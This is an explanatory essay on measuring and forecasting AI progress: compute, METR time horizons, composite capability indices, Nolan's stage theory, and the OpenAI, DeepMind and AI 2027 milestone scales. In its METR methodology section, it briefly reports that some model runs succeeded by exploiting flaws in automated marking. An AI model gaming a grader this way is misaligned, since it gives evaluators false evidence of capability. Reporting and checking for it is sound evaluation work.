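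Distillation also distorts measurements of effective compute. Suppose a leader uses 100 units of compute to train a model, and a follower uses 7 units to train a second model partly on the first model's answers. If the two models score the same, the follower's methods look about 14 times as efficient, even though they relied on a model that took 100 units to train. Some of the progress in the higher efficiency estimates could therefore come from training on other models' answers.

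The same problem arises with any improvement in training data. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains much of what forecasters attribute to better algorithms. Developers buy some of that data, and two of the suppliers each have revenues of around $1 billion. In Davidson's formula, the follower's borrowed answers and the leader's purchased data appear only as higher software efficiency.

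### Leaders, followers and advance warning

Compute should predict the leader's progress better than the followers', since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. A follower's progress also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much of the leader's work it can copy, and whether the leader can prevent the copying. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

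Training compute is hard to test as a measure because leading companies publish little about the computation behind their models. Computing power does not determine which company leads. SpaceX has the largest data centre, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general ability in November 2026. Anthropic may, however, have used more computing power spread over several sites. Compute may still be a better guide to how fast the best models improve than to which company will build them.

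The strongest argument for compute is that forecasters can measure it in advance. Companies order chips long before they use them, and satellites can photograph a data centre during construction. Cottier and Bye could project that Horinger would remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028. Compute also limits how many copies of a model a country can run, which is partly why RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected America's advantage in compute to matter even if Chinese models caught up.

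Development planners valued the investment rate for much the same reason. They could set it in advance but could not know how much growth it would bring. A forecaster today may have a good idea of how much computing power will exist in 2028, but turning that into a takeoff date still depends on Davidson's gap, which he thought could be anywhere from tenfold to 100-million-fold.

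## Task length and composite scores as measures of capability

Forecasters who start from computing power still have to guess how much ability it will produce. They can avoid that guess by measuring ability directly and extending its trend. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. A composite capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score.

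### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean the model works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR usually collects about four attempts per task. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of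 the tasks, METR has no usable times and uses an expert's estimate.

METR then runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers check for runs that succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the chance of success at each task length:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this formula, *a* is higher for more capable models, and *b* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. Suppose a model has even odds on two-hour tasks, and its odds halve with each doubling of length:

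| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is two hours, but its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes and its 99% horizon is about 73 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them.

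The curve describes an average over tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

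### The trend and its revisions

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues tested models dating back to 2019 on 170 tasks, including 66 short ones they wrote themselves. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, and perhaps faster since 2024. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and stronger reasoning and tool use. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years.

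In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, remeasured the newer models, and again found a long-run doubling time of 196 days (METR, 2026). The agreement is reassuring, but the two trend lines share their first three points because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster in recent years than over the whole period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish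 tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's update added much longer tasks, but the figures for how long they take people are mostly estimates.

### Forecasts from different doubling times

Forecasters often tie milestones, such as the automation of AI research, to a particular time horizon, and the dates they get depend heavily on the doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a work month of 167 hours and a work year of 2,000. Reaching a work month takes 6.4 doublings from two hours, or 2.1 from a 40-hour week.

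| Doubling time | From 2 hours to a work month | From 40 hours to a work month | From 40 hours to a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 45 months | 14 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | 26 months | 8 months | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | 23 months | 7 months | 20 months |

Two forecasters who both started from a task length of two hours could disagree by 19 months about when AI would handle tasks that take a person a month of work, only because one used the trend since 2019 and the other used a more recent trend.

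An error in the current horizon matters less when the target is far away. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in METR's timings were as large as the differences between individual people. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest rate.

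Some of the likely errors are in opposite directions. METR ignores failed human attempts, so its times probably understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who already know the background to a task, as employees usually do.

Errors like these do not affect the doubling time if they change every task's length by the same proportion. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and the horizon appear to grow more slowly than it does.

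### Equal multiples, unequal difficulty

Extending the trend also assumes that doubling the horizon is about equally hard at every length. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked this with results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. In METR's formula, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. They allowed the relationship to curve and found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes.

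A model therefore had to improve much less to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although each step is a tenfold increase. The bent line also predicted results more accurately than METR's straight line on tasks outside the data used for fitting, mostly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so some of its successors' apparent progress took place on this easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the leading models are now far beyond 30 minutes. But the longest tasks they studied take only about 30 hours, and there could be another flat stretch beyond that. Horizons would then jump without a comparable gain in ability. If the line became steeper instead, horizon growth could slow while models kept improving at the same rate. Development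 planners took a similar risk when they assumed that the capital-output ratio would stay constant as investment rose.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known composite index. It gives each model one ability score and each benchmark one difficulty score, both on the same scale. A model's expected result depends on the difference:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

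Here *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI knows neither number in advance, so it estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a large table of results. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect them. Psychologists use the same approach, known as item-response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

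*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, explains how Epoch AI sets the scale of its composite index. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and places every other model relative to those two. One point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The two scores are arbitrary and could have been 0 and 1, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI also uses each model's best result on a benchmark, whatever settings produced it, so the index may overstate the performance users get with ordinary settings.

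Unlike the index, a time horizon has a meaning outside the test, because people know what an hour of work is. But the index can include benchmarks that have no human completion times. The two measures may be more alike than their units suggest. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a single ability score for each model from METR's data, and when they rescaled the scores, their graph was almost identical to METR's graph of time horizons.

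Companies also build their own indices. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving on the company's own index. A ratio of rates like 1.9 doesn't depend on where the index's zero is or how large a point is. But it measures progress well only if a one-point gain means about as much at the top of the scale as lower down, and the flat stretch in METR's tasks shows that gains can differ in meaning along a scale.

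A composite score can also conceal large differences between models. Suppose two models take a coding benchmark and a science benchmark that are equally difficult and have the same value of *s*:

| | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 70% |

With only one ability score per model, the formula has to predict the same result on both benchmarks. Its best fit is 70% for each model, which is off by 20 percentage points in all four cases. A company that wanted to automate its programming would find Model A far more useful, although both models have the same composite score.

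The ranking also depends on which tests exist. If someone adds a second coding benchmark and both models do as well on it as on the first, Model A's average rises to 77% and Model B's falls to 63%. Model A now looks more capable, although neither model has changed. GDP weights goods by their prices, whereas the index in this example weights each skill by the number of benchmarks that happen to test it.

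### How much one factor explains

A single score summarises capability well if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything else, and to a large extent they are. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one underlying factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and thought three factors fitted better: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

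The two findings are compatible, because three separate abilities can rise together. Training a model with more effective compute tends to improve all three, so a study that covers both small and very large models will find a strong common factor. That factor may explain much less of the difference between the few leading models in any given month, which are closer in overall ability. A single score is therefore safer for tracking AI over many years than for comparing two current models on a particular job.

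METR's repeated runs also show that a model's success depends on more than its ability and the task's length. If nothing else mattered, a model's repeated runs on the same task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. They actually did so 83% of the time. Part of the difference arises because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian also had to allow for a model being better or worse at a particular task than its general ability would suggest.

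### Horizons outside software

METR compared time horizons across several domains in 2025 and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A forecast that AI will soon have a month-long horizon therefore needs to specify the kind of work.

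A time horizon means very little for some kinds of work. METR found that the time people needed for video-understanding tasks was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded, and later researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. You can still fit a curve to such results and find the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. But if long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than short ones, that length does not separate the tasks the model can do from those it cannot.

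Tasks that require judgement are also hard to fit into the measure, because a program cannot mark them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR does not yet have enough tasks of this kind to estimate a trend.

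### Test tasks and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's agents do on its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A manager who knew only the 46% figure would trust the agents too little with checking training runs and too much with complex inference coding.

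In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), author and investor Ramez Naam argues that forecasts from METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do at work. His comparison uses 80% horizons, which Faisal puts at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for work inside Google. Estimates derived from METR's trend for the same models were 33 and 41 times higher.

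Some of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks employees assign are impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon could be very short even if it handled long tasks well. Its 50% horizon would shrink much less. OpenAI's 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, which is far longer than 16 minutes but only about a twentieth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

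Naam also found that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is a more serious problem for forecasters than the horizon's low level. If real work lagged behind the tests by a constant factor, they could allow for it by adding a few doublings, but that won't work if the gap keeps widening. The evidence so far covers only a few months at one company.

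In 2025, METR found a gap between test results and productivity. It ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

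The trial's result is consistent with the time horizons of the same period because the two measure different things. METR's horizon tasks suit someone new to the project, and the AI works alone. In the trial, the programmers knew their own code very well and had to spend time instructing the AI and checking its work. A model can therefore have a one-hour horizon without saving an expert any time.

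In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up study with newer tools. The results suggested a speed-up, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they would have hated to do without it. The comparison therefore probably left out the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR considered the estimate unreliable.

### Measures that run out of range

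Even a good test stops being useful once the best models answer nearly all of it correctly. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

Such a benchmark cannot measure further progress. Under Epoch AI's formula, a rise from 5% to 97.6% is a very large gain in ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty. If the next model improved by the same amount, its score could rise by only 2.4 points, and a few badly written problems could hide even that. Scores near zero were nearly as uninformative because they do not show whether a model falls slightly or far short of the required ability.

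METR's original tasks ran into the same limit. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans a factor of more than 12, or 13 months of progress at the latest doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours because those measurements are unreliable, so its trend excludes some of the most capable models.

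METR responded by adding longer tasks, but these are expensive to time. Timing a month-long task would take several skilled people a month each, and some of them would fail. METR therefore relies more on estimates of human time, just as these tasks have become more important to forecasters.

Saturation is less of a problem for a composite index, because Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark whenever an old one becomes too easy. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them. The first model to succeed on one could then receive too high a score. Both measures are therefore least certain for the most advanced models, whose results would show whether a takeoff had begun.

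### The trends as forecasts

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that the trend in time horizons is clear enough, over such different kinds of tasks, to suggest that METR is measuring something real. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

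The trend also gave a more accurate forecast than at least one plausible argument against it. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought there were fairly good reasons to expect unusually fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. Companies were training much larger models and greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of just over two hours. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without a very large jump.

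In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The record in January was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The horizon of a working week that METR measured in November, using different tasks, is close to the top of Cotra's range.

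The 2025 paper gives a longer test. The table extends o3's horizon of 110 minutes from April 2025, when METR published it, to November 2026:

| Basis | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months, the trend from 2019 | 12 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 49 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

Task length has continued to grow exponentially, but faster than its long-run rate. A forecast based on the average doubling time since 2019 would have been too low by a factor of more than three, while one based on a doubling time of four months would have been close. In April 2025, little more than a year of data supported the faster rate, and Kwa and colleagues had mentioned it only as a possibility.

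## Scales of AI stages and what they claim

Some AI companies and forecasters divide progress into named stages, as Rostow did, rather than tracking it with continuous measures such as training compute, time horizons and capability indices. Researchers have already tested a similar stage theory from the 1970s, which described how organizations learn to use computers.

### Nolan's stages of corporate computing

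The management scholar Richard Nolan published the theory in 1973 and revised it until 1979. *Evolution and organizational information systems* (King and Kraemer, 1984) describes each version. In the first version, an organization brings in computers for basic needs (initiation) and lets their use spread until costs rise sharply (contagion). Managers then impose budgets and central planning (control). Finally, they refine those controls so that spending slows and brings larger benefits (integration).

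Nolan based the stages on three firms whose computing budgets seemed to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. He put the boundaries between stages at the curve's turning points. He also used the budget as a proxy for many other factors, including sales, business strategy, management practices and how the firms used their computers. He adopted some of Kuznets's requirements for a theory of stages, namely those on testable characteristics and on the link from each stage to the next.

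King and Kraemer doubted that one variable, the budget, could represent so many others, and Nolan had not explained what connected them. They also saw a risk of circular reasoning, because new technology and management policies help shape the budget, which Nolan then used to show when technology and policies had changed. The S-curve was weak evidence for the stages because, according to Datamation's *Stages of growth*, it can depict the beginning, growth and maturity of "anything whatever".

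In 1977 Henry Lucas and Jimmy Sutton tested the curve on the computing budgets of California counties. Spending grew roughly in a straight line, with no turning points to mark where a stage began or ended. This is evidence against using budgets to identify stages, but the counties could still have gone through stages that did not show up in their budgets.

Other researchers looked for the stages without relying on budgets. A 1981 study of 273 organizations tested the hypothesis that more "mature" computing departments would have more formal arrangements for managing data, and did not find support for it. King and Kraemer had studied 56 cities in ten countries and found that those with the most mature policies had the worst problems with computing. Those cities may have adopted the policies because of their problems, but Nolan had expected maturity to bring computing under control.

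Drury's *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth* (1983) tested the full set of signs that Nolan had prescribed for each stage and could not confirm the theory, although single signs were related to particular management issues. Mahmood and Becker's *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems* (1985) was more favourable, finding that Nolan's measures of maturity, taken together, were related to user satisfaction. So the measures contained some useful information, but this does not show that organizations mature in Nolan's order.

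Izak Benbasat and colleagues reviewed seven studies from the previous six years in *A critique of the stage hypothesis* (1984). They found that the evidence cast "considerable doubt" on the stages as an explanation of how computing grows in organizations, though practitioners had widely accepted them.

Nolan's main forecast also failed. He expected spending to level off as organizations reached the fourth stage, but it kept growing fast. In 1979 he attributed this to new technology and new knowledge, and extended the model to six stages. King and Kraemer called the change "merely a rewrite of the premises". This is a little harsh, since Nolan and a co-author had predicted in 1974 that database software would set off new S-curves. But if any new technology can start another curve, the model can fit almost any pattern of spending.

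King and Kraemer thought Nolan's model mostly described the direction of change, towards maturity, and explained much less about how that change happens. A theory of direction can be right, but it is hard to test except by comparing it with past events or waiting to see whether its predictions come true. Some AI scales likewise only list levels, while others try to explain how AI gets from one level to the next.

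### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI shared its five-tier scale with employees in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions from an internal document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions |
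| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization |

Quartz described a reasoner as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Bloomberg said an agent could act for a user over several days. OpenAI placed itself at level one, close to level two.

The numbering suggests that OpenAI expected AI to reach the levels in this order, but the definitions do not require it. A system that designed new drugs but could not hold a conversation would meet the definition of level four but not level one. OpenAI said it might change the levels.

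Some of the order may have a causal explanation. An agent has to solve problems as they come up, and small errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Better reasoning may therefore have to come before long independent work. But a person who checks each step could make up for weak reasoning, much as German banks made up for a shortage of private capital in Gerschenkron's account. OpenAI's brief definitions do not address this.

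No single metric determines the level, and the definitions would be hard to turn into tests. For example, a search engine can "aid in invention". Fortune (2024) also asked where superintelligence belongs on the scale. An AI that does the work of an organization could be about as capable as the people it replaces or far more capable, and OpenAI would put both at level five.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

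Google DeepMind's scale has clearer thresholds. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates an AI system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Except at the lowest levels, it compares the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so it would judge the system's English writing against that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
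|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
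| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

A general system needs to reach the threshold on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. By this standard, Morris and colleagues considered ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI" in September 2023. It wrote short essays and simple code at the "Competent" level but fell short on most other tasks.

"Levels of AGI" orders its levels by performance but does not predict a steady climb through them. It suggests that progress might speed up once AI can learn new skills. It leaves open which abilities will come first, and warns that strong chemical engineering skills could be dangerous if they arrive before strong ethical reasoning. It also does not require narrow systems to precede general ones. AlphaFold was already superhuman at one task when general systems were still at the lowest AI level.

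They did not choose the tasks or set a pass mark, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten, the 60th on three and the 20th on one:

| Share of tasks that must meet the threshold | The system's level |
|---|---|
| More than half | Expert |
| At least 90% | Competent |
| All | Emerging |

Morris and colleagues thought the pass mark should be very high but probably below 100%, since people are uneven too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating every system as either narrow or general, and used five degrees of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

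A later Google DeepMind framework replaces the single level with a profile. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing AI with people on each. A system could be at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 30th for learning, and the profile would show both. The framework puts the faculties in no particular order.

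Burnell and colleagues also propose a different comparison group: a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education, rather than people skilled at each task. This would be a much lower bar for a specialized skill such as programming, because the median adult in that sample may not be able to program at all. A result under the new framework therefore does not translate directly into one of the 2023 levels.

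### The AI 2027 milestones

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland defined their milestones by how much AI research a system could take over. They did so for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how much each milestone would speed up improvements in AI software, and how long people would need to reach the next one without AI's help:

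| Milestone | Definition | Speed-up | Time to the next, without AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding for AI research as well as the company's best coder, but 30 times faster | 5 times | 15% chance of none; otherwise about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best AI researcher, 30 times faster | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpasses the best researcher by twice the margin by which that person surpasses the company's median researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
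| Artificial superintelligence | Surpasses the best professional by a similar doubled margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – |

A company must also be able to run many copies. For the superhuman coder, that means 30 copies for each of the company's human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the margins in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), a superintelligent researcher's is worth 16 times the best researcher's (four doublings).

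The speed-ups causally link the milestones. Research that would take humans 19 years at the usual pace would take about nine months at 25 times that pace and about four weeks at 250 times. Because research keeps speeding up along the way, the forecast median dates for the superhuman researcher and the superintelligent researcher are only four months apart.

They expected a superhuman coder to speed up research much less than it sped up coding. Even if AI wrote code about 100 times faster, researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding took four-fifths of a research project's time, doing it instantly would make the project only five times as fast.

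These numbers are mostly guesses, and some of the ranges are enormous. The 80% range for the last step, which they thought would take people 95 years, is 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The revised milestones

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the superhuman coder with a less demanding "automated coder" that can take over all of a project's coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a practical test for this milestone, which a company passes when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

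People could still be useful at that point. Suppose a company can produce 100 units of software a month with its engineers alone, 110 with AI alone and 300 with both. It would give up the engineers before the AI, but would much rather keep both. The test is also hard to apply from outside, because companies rarely have to choose between the two.

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI does all the research, and its progress depends partly on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some simulations go from full automation of research to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more computing power. Rostow's critics thought he had neglected the possibility of stalls.

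The forecasters used METR's time horizon to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, but not to define one. This is a safer use of a single metric than Nolan's, because a bad estimate changes the date but not the definition. They still had to guess what horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. In mid-2026 the group added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

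The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because of changes to the modelling rather than new evidence about AI. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### What nested definitions guarantee

The order of the main milestones stayed the same through these revisions because it mostly follows from their definitions. AI cannot become better than every expert at every cognitive task before it becomes better than them at coding, because coding is one of those tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland made the same point about their first step, arguing that the superhuman coder "cannot come after" the superhuman researcher because coding is part of AI research.

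In general, if every system that meets definition B also meets definition A, then:

date of A ≤ date of B

The formula requires only that superintelligence not arrive before the superhuman coder. Superintelligence could arrive a month later, a century later, or never. Both could also arrive on the same day if coding were the last skill AI mastered.

DeepMind's performance levels are nested too. A system that scores at the 99th percentile on a set of tasks has also passed the 90th, so every "Exceptional" system also meets the "Expert" standard, as long as the tasks and the pass mark stay the same. The first "Exceptional" system could still appear without any "Expert" system before it. OpenAI's levels are not nested, so their order could be wrong.

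Nesting also requires the more advanced definition to include every condition of the earlier one. A superintelligence that coded better than any human but ran slowly and cost a million dollars an hour would not be a superhuman coder in Kokotajlo and Lifland's sense, which requires speed and many affordable copies.

After the superintelligent AI researcher, the revised list adds an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This part of the order is a prediction, because neither definition implies the other. An AI could be brilliant at machine learning research and poor at law, or it could match the best people in every field without far surpassing them in any. If AI matched experts in every field first, the order would be wrong.

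For the nested milestones, a forecaster has to predict how large the gaps are and what closes them. Kokotajlo and Lifland broke down the first gap, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, into four possibilities:

| What the superhuman coder still lacks | Probability | Time for people to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 15% | None |
| Skills that developers can train without more computing power | 25% | 2 years |
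| Skills that take much more computing power to train | 30% | About 5 years |
| Something that requires new scientific ideas | 30% | About 5 years |

If models trained mainly on code also became good at choosing experiments, the gap would probably be small. It might be larger because, while a program can check whether code passes its tests, judging whether a paper contributes to its field is much harder. If developers need such judgements to train a model to do good research, fast progress in coding may not carry over to research.

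### How the scales meet Kuznets's criteria

| Kuznets's criterion | OpenAI | DeepMind's 2023 levels | *AI 2027* and its revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable marks | Weak: short descriptions | Partial: percentiles, but no set tasks or pass mark | Partial: precise definitions that are hard to measure |
| Marks found in no other stage | No: one system can converse, reason and act | Yes, if each level ends where the next begins | Yes, but a stage may last no time at all |
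| How the stage arises | Not explained | Not explained | AI takes over more of AI research |
| How it leads to the next | Not explained | A suggestion that learning new skills may speed up progress | Faster research closes the next gap sooner |
| Cases covered | Progress towards AGI | AI systems of all kinds | A leading AI company |

DeepMind's levels fail the explanatory criteria largely because Morris and colleagues designed them to classify systems, not to explain how AI improves. A classification can be useful without a theory of change, but it would be a mistake to use the levels as a forecast and assume that AI will spend some time at each.

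The *AI 2027* milestones come closest to a stage theory in Kuznets's sense. Their order follows from their definitions, but it is also causal, because automating part of the research is supposed to speed up the rest. This causal claim makes the milestones more informative than OpenAI's list and gives critics more to dispute. A critic can accept every definition and still argue that experiments, rather than coders, limit AI research, so even a superhuman coder would barely speed it up.

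None of the three orders rests on repeated observation, since there is not yet one complete AI takeoff to observe.

### A shared vocabulary and triggers for safeguards

A scale can be useful even if it predicts nothing. Morris and colleagues modelled theirs partly on the levels of driving automation, which give carmakers and regulators a common way to describe what a car can do. Their levels can likewise help separate real disagreements about AI from disputes over words. Two researchers had argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, which Morris and colleagues matched to their "Emerging" level. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues thought closer to "Exceptional". People using these two definitions could disagree about whether AGI had arrived while agreeing completely about what the models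 could do.

Morris and colleagues also rated autonomy separately, on a six-level scale from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. More capable AI makes greater autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. A hospital could use an expert-level system only to give second opinions. A regulator who looked only at capability would not distinguish that hospital from one that let the same system treat patients unsupervised.

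Levels can also trigger safety measures. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. For each level, it identifies dangerous capabilities and sets out how the company must contain or restrict models that have them. Such a rule does not depend on capabilities arriving in a fixed order. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company needs safeguards whether or not the model can also run an organization.

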